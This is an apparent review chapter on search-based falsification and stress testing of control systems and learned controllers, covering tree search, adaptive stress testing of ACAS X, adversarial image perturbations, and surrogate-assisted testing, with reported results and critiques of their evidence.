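The score contains nothing about how likely such a drive is on a real road, a factor that some other tree searches reward.

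### Progressive widening

The basic algorithm tries every branch of a node before it goes deeper. With 15 branches and 20 visits, it uses 15 visits on the first interval and the other five on the second. It never reaches the third, so the optimiser has to handle the rest of the drive alone. If each exact throttle value had its own branch, the search would never leave the first level.

With progressive widening, the search adds a branch to a node only while the node has fewer than C × N^α branches, where N is the number of times the search has visited the node. Otherwise, it follows an existing branch. Zhang and colleagues set C to 0.7 and α to 0.85, which allows five branches after 10 visits and nine after 20.

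Because some branches may never be tried, their version also uses the optimiser to choose new ones. It runs the optimiser over an untried part of the input range and makes the region containing the best value found the new branch.

### How much the tree helps a local search

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight requirements for three simulated systems: the transmission, a controller for an engine's air-fuel mix, and a floating robot with four thrusters. They combined the tree with three optimisers from the falsification tool Breach: CMA-ES, simulated annealing, and a version of Nelder-Mead, which keeps a small group of points and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

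Each pair in the table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, first for the optimiser alone and then for the optimiser under the basic tree.

| Requirement | Random testing | CMA-ES | Nelder-Mead | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 9 |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 10 | 3 → 8 |
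| Speed stays below 100, or above 65 at the end | 0 | 4 → 7 | 0 → 7 | 0 → 8 |
| Engine speed does not drop suddenly from a peak | 0 | 3 → 9 | 0 → 7 | 3 → 7 |
| Fuel mix stays within 5% of its target | 6 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 5 |
| Fuel mix is not 1% off for four seconds | 10 | 3 → 7 | 0 → 2 | 6 → 8 |
| Robot does not arrive slowly at a given point | 4 | 10 → 10 | 0 → 10 | 3 → 10 |
| Total out of 80 | 41 | 56 → 73 | 30 → 66 | 25 → 65 |

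The tree never reduced the number of successes, and it helped most on requirements that were hard for the optimisers. On the fourth requirement, which traps local search, random testing found nothing in ten attempts, but all three optimisers succeeded in most trials when the tree chose the regions they searched.

With only ten trials, CMA-ES's rise from 4 to 7 could easily be chance, but annealing's rise from 0 to 8 could not. The zeros for Nelder-Mead are weaker evidence than they seem, because Breach's version uses a fixed sequence of starting points, so its ten trials were the same trial repeated.

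The tree also takes longer. When CMA-ES succeeded on the fourth requirement, it needed 209 seconds on average alone and 787 seconds with the tree. The optimiser alone was allowed up to 900 seconds per trial, so a shorter time limit does not explain its failures. Progressive widening brought the totals to 75, 67 and 69, a small gain that came largely from the requirement about engine speed.

Random testing was a surprisingly strong baseline. It found a violation in all ten trials of the four-second fuel requirement, while no guided method, with or without progressive widening, found one in more than eight. Annealing on its own beat random testing on only two of the eight requirements. Zhang and colleagues explain that annealing explores widely but keeps only one good run to build on, and that tree search compensates by keeping several good beginnings. Abbas and colleagues got much better results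 with S-TaLiRo's annealing on a similar transmission model, so Breach's implementation or settings may partly explain the weak results here.

Settings certainly affected the tree. Zhang and colleagues gave each combination of tree and optimiser a set of values that worked well across the eight requirements, which favours the tree a little. They then varied the settings on the fourth requirement:

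| Setting | CMA-ES | Nelder-Mead | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.02 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| c = 0.2 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| c = 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| c = 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 intervals | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 intervals | 5 | 6 | 3 |

With almost no exploration, Nelder-Mead and annealing nearly always failed. The number of intervals mattered even more. Three intervals were too few for any search to succeed, while ten made the tree deeper without giving the search more visits to explore it. Nelder-Mead also depended on how finely the tree divided the inputs. It succeeded four times when throttle and brake were each divided into two parts, and ten times when each was divided into five. A tester with a new system would need to run additional simulations to find the right values for these settings.

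None of the three models had a learned component.

### Trying simple inputs first

Ernst and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the two-layered search, doubted that the selection score suits falsification. MCTS normally scores a move by how often it leads to a win, but a falsifier stops at the first failure it finds, so it has no wins to count. They found it plausible but questionable to use the lowest robustness instead of a win rate. They also thought the score's fixed way of balancing exploration and exploitation was often a poor fit.

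Their tool, FalStar, makes random choices instead. Based on the observation that simple inputs, or slight variations on them, break many requirements, it sorts input choices into levels, from simple to fine. For the transmission, the simplest level contains only the extremes, such as full throttle with no brake, held for 15 seconds at a time. The next level adds the midpoint of each range, the one after that adds the quarter points, and so on, with shorter intervals at each level. At each step, FalStar first picks a level. In a search with six levels, it initially picks the simplest about half the time, and each further level half as often as the one before. As it uses up the simple options, it moves on to finer ones.

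It then picks one of four strategies with equal probability:

- try a setting it has not tried at this point in the drive
- repeat any setting it has tried
- repeat the setting with the lowest robustness so far
- repeat the setting that led to the lowest robustness after further steps

Ernst and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of seven requirements, with at most 300 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those trials took.

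| Requirement | Random testing | CMA-ES | FalStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 43 (107) | 50 (40) | 50 (8.5) |
| Speed is above 30 in third gear | 50 (41) | 50 (13) | 50 (33) |
| Speed is above 40 in fourth gear | 49 (67) | 6 (18) | 50 (23) |
| Speed does not stay between 50 and 60 | 19 (151) | 50 (145) | 50 (86) |
| Fuel mix recovers after a throttle jump | 15 (129) | 41 (121) | 50 (3.9) |
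| All seven requirements, out of 350 | 214 | 296 | 350 |

FalStar succeeded in every trial. Its result on the fuel mix was the most striking because that requirement applies only when the throttle jumps between a value below 8.8 and one above 40, and a search that starts with the extremes produces such jumps at once. Starting with the extremes also helps with the first requirement, since full throttle with no brake is the obvious way to speed. FalStar would have less of an advantage on a system that fails only at some precise middle setting. Ernst and colleagues credit much of the success to the large share of inputs that violate typical requirements. The abstract of a later paper on the method, *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search*, makes a weaker claim, reporting performance comparable to or better than that of existing techniques.

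FalStar simulates every test from start to finish, even when two tests share their first 18 seconds. A search tree could save time by running the shared part once, saving the simulator's state and continuing from there twice. But in Simulink, the commercial simulation environment that these models run in, pausing and restarting can take longer than a whole new run. FalStar can still abandon a test early in the search, because it computes the lowest robustness that any continuation could reach. If that number is above zero, for example because a deadline has passed, no continuation can produce a violation.

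### Inputs that react to the system

In both of these searches, the choice at each level doesn't depend on what the car is doing at that moment. Reinforcement learning removes this limit by having a program observe the system after each interval, choose the next input and receive a reward. Over many runs, the program learns which inputs lead to high rewards in which situations. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a reward that increases as the current robustness falls.

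They compared two such learners, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples inputs and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. Each method had 20 trials of up to 200 simulations on the transmission model. On a speed-limit requirement, DDQN succeeded in every trial and A3C in 65%, while the two older methods never succeeded. On a requirement about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of trials, A3C in 75%, annealing in 20% and DDQN in 10%. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that the learners had trouble because gears change in whole steps, and that DDQN tends to choose extreme inputs, which do not violate that requirement. They reported each method's results at its best interval length and did not include random testing.

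### Tree search on systems with neural networks

Researchers developed these methods on conventional controllers, and only a few early studies had tried falsification on learned ones when *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) was published. An annual competition for falsification tools now includes some learned controllers. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark in which a neural network must hold a levitating magnet at a position that the tester keeps changing. The magnet must settle close to each new position soon after the change.

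ForeSee, one of the competing tools, grew out of the 2018 tree search, but the branches of its tree represent parts of the requirement instead of time intervals. The tree search selects a part, CMA-ES searches for ten generations for an input that violates it, and the result influences which part the tree search selects next. ForeSee never compares the robustness of two parts directly, so one part can't mask another.

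Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. The brackets again give the average number of simulations in successful trials.

| Requirement | Random testing | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) |
| Car: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (8) | 7 (52) |
| Magnet: settles, 3% tolerance | 10 (39) | 10 (73) |
| Magnet: settles, 4% tolerance | 0 | 9 (326) |
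| Magnet: three conditions on its path at once | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows for the magnet use the same network and differ only in the tolerance. At 3%, random testing finds a violation in half as many simulations as ForeSee. At 4%, violations are rarer, and random testing fails in all ten trials while ForeSee succeeds in nine. Guided search had the same kind of advantage on conventional systems, and here it carries over to a learned controller. Random testing does better on the engine requirement, where it finds a violation after about eight simulations, while three of the ForeSee trials find none.

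These results support searching over the parts of a requirement, but they do not show whether a tree over time would do as well. On the car's speed limit, a reinforcement-learning tool called CRLFal did better than ForeSee, succeeding in all ten trials with an average of 31 simulations. However, it searched a more restricted set of inputs, in which throttle and brake can jump only every five seconds. CRLFal has no results for the magnet.

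Elimelech and Lahijanian (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, use a rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT), a structure from robot path planning, to test systems with neural-network controllers. Each node is a state the system has reached, such as a position and speed. The search picks a target state, often in an unexplored part of the space, and extends the tree towards it from a nearby node. The method treats the controller as a black box and aims to find a failure with as few queries to the network as possible. It can use a tester's knowledge of the system but doesn't require any. Corso and colleagues note that path planners of this kind can't be used when the environment is also a black box, because they need to see the state of the simulation.

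The levels of a tree can also represent steps in building a scene. *TUMB at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes TUMB, a drone-testing tool that uses MCTS to place obstacles of different sizes in the drone's path. The tool was entered in a contest that Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues organised because they saw too little research on testing drones in simulation (*SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, 2024).

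### Changing an image one pixel at a time

A program can alter an image in a sequence of small steps, and each step can be a level of a search tree, even though the image itself has no time order. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) used this approach in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* to search for the smallest change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

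The search is modelled as a game between two players. The first picks a distinctive spot in the image. These spots are found by SIFT, a standard image-processing method that doesn't look inside the network. The second player picks a pixel near that spot and sets it to its highest or lowest value. In the experiments the two players cooperate, so they act as a single search. A playout continues with random choices until the network misclassifies the image or the changes exceed a limit. The reward is one divided by the size of the change, so smaller changes score higher.

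Wicker and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of one minute per image. They compared the results with published figures for two attacks that use the network's internals. The comparison uses the average number of values changed, where a grey pixel has one value and a colour pixel has three.

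| Method | Uses network internals | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | yes | 8.5 | 5.8 to 17.4 |
| Tree search | no | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, two versions | yes | 17 and 20 | 25 and 20 |

The tree search needed smaller changes than JSMA. It needed larger changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, but the comparison on CIFAR10 is unclear because the published figure of 5.8 counts pixels, each of which could contain up to three changed values. Both attacks were slower than the tree search. JSMA takes several minutes per image, and the Carlini-Wagner attack takes about ten times as long.

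They also tested the network that had won a public contest for recognising traffic lights in dashboard photographs. Changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 values was enough to alter the network's answer, and the search took about 0.3 seconds per image. When the researchers aimed for the most dangerous error, they got the network to classify each of 500 other images as green by changing an average of 3.23 values, slightly more than the three values in one pixel.

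This showed that the network was alarmingly fragile, but it is weak evidence that the tree search helped, because Wicker and colleagues did not compare it with random pixel changes. If changing one pixel in the right area often suffices, a random search around the same spots might also have succeeded within a second.

Here too, MCTS is guaranteed to find the smallest successful change that the allowed steps can produce, provided it explores the whole tree. If the steps are small enough and there is a known limit on how fast the network's confidence can change between similar images, a complete search that finds nothing would also prove that no misclassified image exists within the chosen distance. But Wicker and colleagues estimate that there are about 1,000²⁰ game states for the small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ordinary photographs, which is too many to search completely. In practice, their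 search stops when time runs out or when its result has not improved for a set number of rounds.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) works towards a partial guarantee by bounding the maximum safe radius, the largest distance from an image within which the network's answer stays correct. Any misclassified image found by a search gives an upper bound, because the network has failed at that distance. A lower bound requires showing that no smaller change causes a misclassification, which sampling cannot do. The method therefore combines MCTS with two systematic game-tree searches, A* and alpha-beta pruning, and reports a range for the radius.

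## Searching for the most likely failure

The searches described so far accept any run that breaks the requirement, and most of them try to minimise the robustness, but they ignore how often such a run would happen outside the simulator. This matters because a hostile enough environment can make almost any vehicle crash. A tester can exclude such crashes by adding assumptions to the requirement, but then has to decide in advance which behaviour is unreasonable. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of that name that ranks failures by probability and looks for the one that needs the least unusual behaviour from the environment.

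In the parking example, the worst failure might involve a pedestrian who sprints out and stops in front of a fast-moving car, while the most likely failure might be a slow bump after someone hesitates halfway across. The slow bump's robustness is closer to zero, but an engineer may well want to fix it first.

### How the method scores a path

The search's moves are disturbances, meaning anything random in the environment, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's next step. The tester supplies a disturbance model, which gives the probability density p(x | s) of each disturbance x in state s. The method treats disturbances at different times as independent, so the density of a whole path is the product of the densities of its steps. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which suits reinforcement learning because it maximises a sum of rewards. The reward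 has three parts:

- log p(x | s) for every disturbance along the way
- a bonus of zero or more if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which it missed

Suppose a pedestrian's departures from normal speed at each of four steps follow a bell curve. A departure of z standard deviations adds −z²/2 to the log-probability, apart from a constant that is the same for all three invented paths below.

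| Path | Departures | Log-probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunge | 0, 0, 0, 4 | −8 | Collision |
| Drift | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | Collision |
| Ordinary walk | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Misses by 1.5 m |

The drift is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the lunge. With no bonus and a miss distance in metres, however, the ordinary walk scores −1.5, higher than both collisions, so the search would return a safe run. Lee and colleagues therefore call for a large gap between the bonus and the miss penalty. With a bonus of 100, the drift ranks first and the lunge second. Among paths that end in failure, the score depends only on likelihood, not on severity.

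The measure of likelihood also affects the ranking. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and replaced the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance. For a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations from the expected value. The lunge and the drift would then both receive a penalty of 4, because this measure does not square the departures as the log-probability under a bell curve does.

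### Steering a simulator by its random seeds

A tree search has to return to earlier points in a run and try something else. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of the software they were testing, and they could not read or restore its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random number generator. A seed determines the generator's random values, so the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run. Each node in their tree is a list of seeds, and the search returns to a node by restarting the simulation and replaying the list.

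The search otherwise follows standard MCTS with progressive widening. It draws new seeds uniformly, so every new branch is an ordinary sample from the disturbance model. After each step, the simulator returns the density of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, the miss distance and whether the run has ended. The falsification trees kept the lowest robustness, but here each branch's value is the average reward of the runs through it, so the program stores the best complete run separately.

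Because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, the search can't make a small change to a run that nearly failed, such as having the pedestrian walk slightly faster. It can only keep the beginning of the run and draw new endings.

Koren and Kochenderfer handle hidden state with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. The network generates each disturbance from the previous one and the starting conditions, so one trained network can cover a range of them, such as a car starting between 26 and 44 m from the crossing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) also uses a recurrent network, to test a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulator assembled from closed models.

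### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel introduced the method in 2015 to test a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The 2018 study gives fuller results for ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X gets its advice from numerical optimisation rather than a trained network, so the results are stronger evidence about the search method than about learned components.

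A run failed if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew starting positions from a statistical model of US radar data, choosing ones likely to lead to a near collision. For encounters between three, they placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

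The guided search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starts with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. Plain Monte Carlo simulation, which drew disturbances from the same model without guidance, found none in 100 two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. Nobody knows whether a near collision was possible from the starts where the guided search found none.

The failures fell into several groups:

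- The aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so an instruction to climb took one aircraft towards the other.
- A fast turn shortened the time left before the aircraft met.
- A pilot manoeuvred against the advice before starting to obey it.
- An aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass.
- Three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and all followed the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation.

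The ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about the coordination problem and were both working on it. Lee and colleagues' example has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for an altitude crossing with two aircraft. These numbers are densities rather than probabilities, and they depend on the units and on how many random values the path contains. Comparing them between encounters with different numbers of aircraft is unreliable.

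### Failures that another system avoids

Engineers replacing an old system often want to know where the new one does worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline. The search's reward includes a bonus when the tested system fails and a penalty of the same size when the baseline fails. The reward is also higher when the miss distance is small in the first simulator and large in the second, and it adds the log-probabilities from both.

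The same seed can produce different disturbances once the two systems have given different advice. The pilots may then fly differently, so a difference in outcome does not always come from the advice alone.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| Near collision with | But not with | Failing paths out of 27,000 | Encounters they came from |
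|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The paths from one encounter may be nearly identical, so the last column is the better comparison. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 1 time in 20. Stronger evidence comes from ordinary simulation of very large sets of encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

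The differential search showed more about how the systems differ. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS gave its advice just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed it. Because of the pilots' delays, the aircraft crossed twice more before the near collision. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it.

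The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Researchers have since applied the method to the version for small drones, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*.

### Flight plans with waypoints too close together

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that turns a list of waypoints and wind conditions into a detailed flight path. Each test was a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. The software failed if the length it gave for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. The tree search chose one waypoint at a time but ran the software only on complete plans, because each run took a lot of computation.

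| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real routes from a navigation database | 0 | – |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

Some of the 4,394 failures differ only slightly, because the search kept refining a failure once it had found one, so they do not represent thousands of separate faults. Many come from two identical waypoints in a row. In another example, two waypoints were only 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about three nautical miles past its intended end. The disturbance model used an expert's waypoint settings and placed waypoints 50 nautical miles apart on average, so such close pairs are possible but unlikely. They may be even rarer in practice, since 5,000 samples of real routes produced no failures.

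Moss and colleagues report that the failures their method found were about 13 times as likely as those found by Monte Carlo simulation. Their printed formula divides one log-probability by another, so when both are negative, a higher ratio would mean that their method's failures were less likely. The reported values make sense only as ratios of the densities.

They also changed the reward to favour severe failures. The miss distance d is negative when the software fails, and the reward for a failure is 100 × (log p − d). A mild failure with log p = −200 and d = −50 scores −15,000, while a passing run with the same log p and d = 400 scores −600. Because the formula ranks this mild failure below a clear pass, the search can overlook likely but mild failures.

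### Likely according to which model?

The most likely failure is only as realistic as the disturbance model. In the ACAS X simulations, pilots did not react to the traffic alerts that come before the first instruction, so Lee and colleagues consider the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicts.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, compared adaptive stress testing with a diffusion model on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and each method adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The team repeatedly retrained the diffusion model, which generates sequences of these errors, on the most dangerous 30% of its sequences. Both methods trained on 1,000 runs before the evaluation below.

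| Method | Evaluation runs | Share with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing produced about 30 times as many collisions per run as the diffusion model, but its collisions were far less likely. Its purpose is to find the most likely failure, so it did worse on this objective in this test. It also settled on a single failure pattern, while the diffusion model found more varied ones. The reward may be part of the cause. In the tuning runs, raising the penalty for a run without a collision from 500 to 10,000 increased the failure rate from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from −2,465 to −5,360. Too small a penalty can lead the search to favor safe runs, while too large a penalty can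 outweigh the probability term.

Warner and colleagues set the noise as large as a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors. A sensor that meets the specification should do at least as well, so "most likely" means most likely for a sensor that only just passes. The model also scores the error at each moment separately. If a detector places a vehicle two metres too far left for 20 frames, the model treats this as 20 independent errors, although a real detector may easily repeat the same mistake.

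Ranking by likelihood doesn't remove unavoidable crashes either. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

### Realism without a probability

Good disturbance models are hard to obtain, so some researchers restrict or penalise unrealistic behaviour instead. In earlier ship tests, the search set another ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, which could make that ship move jerkily and keep chasing the tested ship. Sitorus and colleagues let the search choose only the other ship's waypoints. Each waypoint must lie further along that ship's route, and the search can add one only when the ship reaches the previous one.

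Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, make realism part of the score. Their tree search steers one vehicle through simulated Hong Kong traffic. The search receives a reward for a collision and penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns, leaving the lane centre and getting dangerously close to other vehicles. These terms are added together, so the method does not produce a Pareto front. The search subtracts the uncertainty term from a branch's value, instead of adding it, when it is deep in the tree or has tried the branches often enough. This favours branches with reliably good results.

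Over 2,000 runs, 85% of searches produced a collision, compared with 75.6% without the added objectives, and the average number of distinct collisions per run rose from 381 to 428. The realism terms therefore did not make collisions harder to find. But the only other baseline was a vehicle following the traffic simulator's standard driving model, which never crashed. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with random steering or adaptive stress testing. They argue that existing stress-testing methods have no explicit objectives for what happens before the final state, but adaptive stress testing scores the probability of every step.

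It is also unclear what system the 85% describes. The vehicle the search controls is always involved in the collision, and the surrounding traffic follows the simulator's standard model, so no separate driving software is under test. The result shows that a search can make a vehicle crash in dense traffic, often by braking hard, but not that an autonomous car would fail to avoid the crash. To test an autonomous car, an engineer would have to put its software in one of the other vehicles and check whether it could have avoided the crash.

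The evidence for realism is mixed. Subtracting the uncertainty term roughly halved the penalty for harsh acceleration, from 107 to 52. However, ordinary driving without search received a larger penalty for emergency braking than either version of the search, so the emergency braking penalty does not separate normal from abnormal driving. Li and colleagues present higher CO₂ emissions as a sign of more complex traffic. Their full method produced more CO₂ than ordinary driving, but 11% less than the version that always added the uncertainty term.

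A realism penalty is easier to use than a disturbance model because it needs no data on how often people brake or swerve. But an engineer can't use it to show that one crash is 400 times as likely as another, because its weights are based on the tester's view of what looks reasonable.

### The probability of failure is a separate question

Neither approach estimates how often the system fails. The ACAS X search found near collisions from 18% of its two-aircraft starts, while ordinary simulation of nearly six million encounters with a later prototype gave a rate of about 0.017%. In the truck study, the 94.6% measures how well the search learned to cause crashes. The 2,000 Monte Carlo runs are better evidence of the failure rate. None of them ended in a collision, which gives 95% confidence that the truck would crash in less than 0.15% of such cut-ins under the chosen noise model.

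The most likely failure can come from a fault that accounts for few of the system's failures. Suppose one fault causes a failure only after one exact sequence of events, which has a probability of one in a million. Another fault causes a failure after any of 10,000 different sequences, each with a probability of one in 100 million. The first fault produces the most likely failure, but the second causes failures 100 times as often.

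Importance sampling can turn a biased search for failures into an estimate of their total probability. The tester samples runs from a distribution q that makes failures common, and weights each failure by p/q, its probability under the realistic model divided by its probability under q. Suppose a system fails only in strong gusts, which occur in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and q makes them occur in half of all runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 40 of 100 runs fail, the estimated probability is 40 × 0.002/100, or 0.08%.

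*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses failures found by adaptive stress testing to build such a distribution. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses one procedure to search for failures, find the most likely one and estimate the total probability of failure. The estimate is unbiased only if q can produce every kind of failure that the realistic model can. If a search has settled on one pattern of failure, a distribution built from its results may almost never produce the others, and the estimate will usually be too low.

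## Surrogate models and cheaper simulators

The methods described so far all spend most of their time running a simulator. Sorting a population or picking a branch takes a fraction of a second, but the simulator run that follows can take minutes. Total search time is roughly the number of runs times the time per run, divided by the number of machines.

*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) reports run times from 19 seconds for the valet parking system to about 84 minutes for a satellite model. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* (Ul Haq, 2022) reports 5 to 10 minutes per run for Pylot, a driving system that contains several neural networks.

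| System | Time per run | 1,000 runs on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Valet parking | 19 seconds | 5 hours |
| Emergency braking | 1.2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Pylot | 5 to 10 minutes | 3.5 to 7 days |
| Satellite | 84 minutes | 58 days |

Running tests on more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. It helps only if the search has several tests ready at once, as NSGA-II does and a single annealing search does not. The other options are to simulate fewer tests or to make each simulation faster.

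### Replacing some runs with predictions

A surrogate model is a fast predictor that a tester fits to the results of earlier runs. A typical search with a surrogate works like this:

1. Simulate a starting set of test inputs and record their scores.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score from the test input.
3. Let the search propose many candidates, and predict a score for each.
4. Discard the unpromising candidates, or rank them all and keep the best.
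5. Run the remaining candidates in the simulator, where the oracle gives the verdict.
6. Add the new results to the data, refit the model and return to step 3.

Some testers use a surrogate's predictions only to filter out poor candidates, while others search entirely on the surrogate and simulate only the final tests. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, describes a rule for deciding which tests to run, based on the surrogate's expected error. If the predicted robustness is 3 and the expected error is 1, the true value should lie between 2 and 4, so the program accepts the test as a pass without running it. If the prediction is 0.5, the range includes both passes and failures, so the program runs the test.

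A surrogate's missed failures are much harder to notice than its false alarms. A false alarm wastes one run, but when the surrogate wrongly predicts a pass, the tester skips the test and never sees the failure. Refitting may not correct this error, because most of the new data comes from regions where the surrogate already predicts failures. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because if 2% of tests fail, a model that always predicts a pass is 98% accurate. A tester can estimate how many failures the surrogate misses by simulating a random sample of the discarded candidates.

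### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose a tester can afford 1,000 runs, and 2% of the candidates that the search proposes would fail. Without a surrogate, the search finds 20 failures. With one, the tester first spends 200 runs on random training inputs, which in this example reveal no failures. If the surrogate then discards 60% of the candidates, the remaining 800 runs are enough to deal with 2,000 candidates, of which 40 would fail. The result depends on how many of those 40 the surrogate discards by mistake:

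| Share of failures discarded | Failures found |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 25% | 30 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 60% | 16 |

The break-even point is 50%. At 60%, the surrogate is no better than discarding candidates at random, and the training runs have cost the tester four failures. In general, a surrogate increases the number of failures found if

(N − T)(1 − m)/(1 − d) > N

where N is the total number of runs, T is the number used for training, d is the share of candidates discarded and m is the share of failures discarded.

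Training can easily use up the simulator runs that a surrogate saves. With 600 training runs instead of 200, the other 400 would cover 1,000 candidates containing 20 failures, so even a surrogate that discarded no failures would only match a search without one. Using the same surrogate in several searches spreads the training runs across them. The formula also counts all failures equally. If the discarded failures share a cause that appears nowhere else, 30 failures found with a surrogate may be less useful than 20 found without one.

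### Neural networks inside NSGA-II

In their 2016 study, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, an IEE camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians. Each simulation took two minutes on average. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. NSGA-II minimised the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's distance from the most urgent warning area, and the time to collision. A separate neural network predicted each of these three values.

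The program used a 95% confidence range to give each prediction an optimistic and a pessimistic value. Suppose it predicts a distance of 3 m, give or take 1 m, and distance is the only objective. If the next population is already full of tests below 2 m, the program discards the candidate, because even its optimistic value of 2 m is too high. If the range were 1 to 5 m, the program might have to simulate the candidate. Every test that enters the next population has been simulated.

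If no true value is better than its optimistic prediction, this method selects the same tests as ordinary NSGA-II would from the same candidates. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues put the chance of this at about 97.5% per generation, but that figure applies to a single prediction, and a generation of ten candidates has 30. If the errors were independent, more than half of the generations would contain at least one value better than its optimistic prediction, though many of these errors would not change the selection.

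The surrogates reduced the average number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. In 150-minute searches, the average quality of the Pareto front was higher with surrogates, but the difference was not statistically significant over 40 searches. The worst search with surrogates was much better than the worst without, which matters to a tester who has time for only one search.

The time for these searches did not include generating the training data. The researchers simulated 1,000 test inputs to develop the networks, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. One 150-minute search has time for about 75 simulations, and the surrogates saved the equivalent of about 20. At that rate, it would take about 50 searches to recover the time spent generating the training data.

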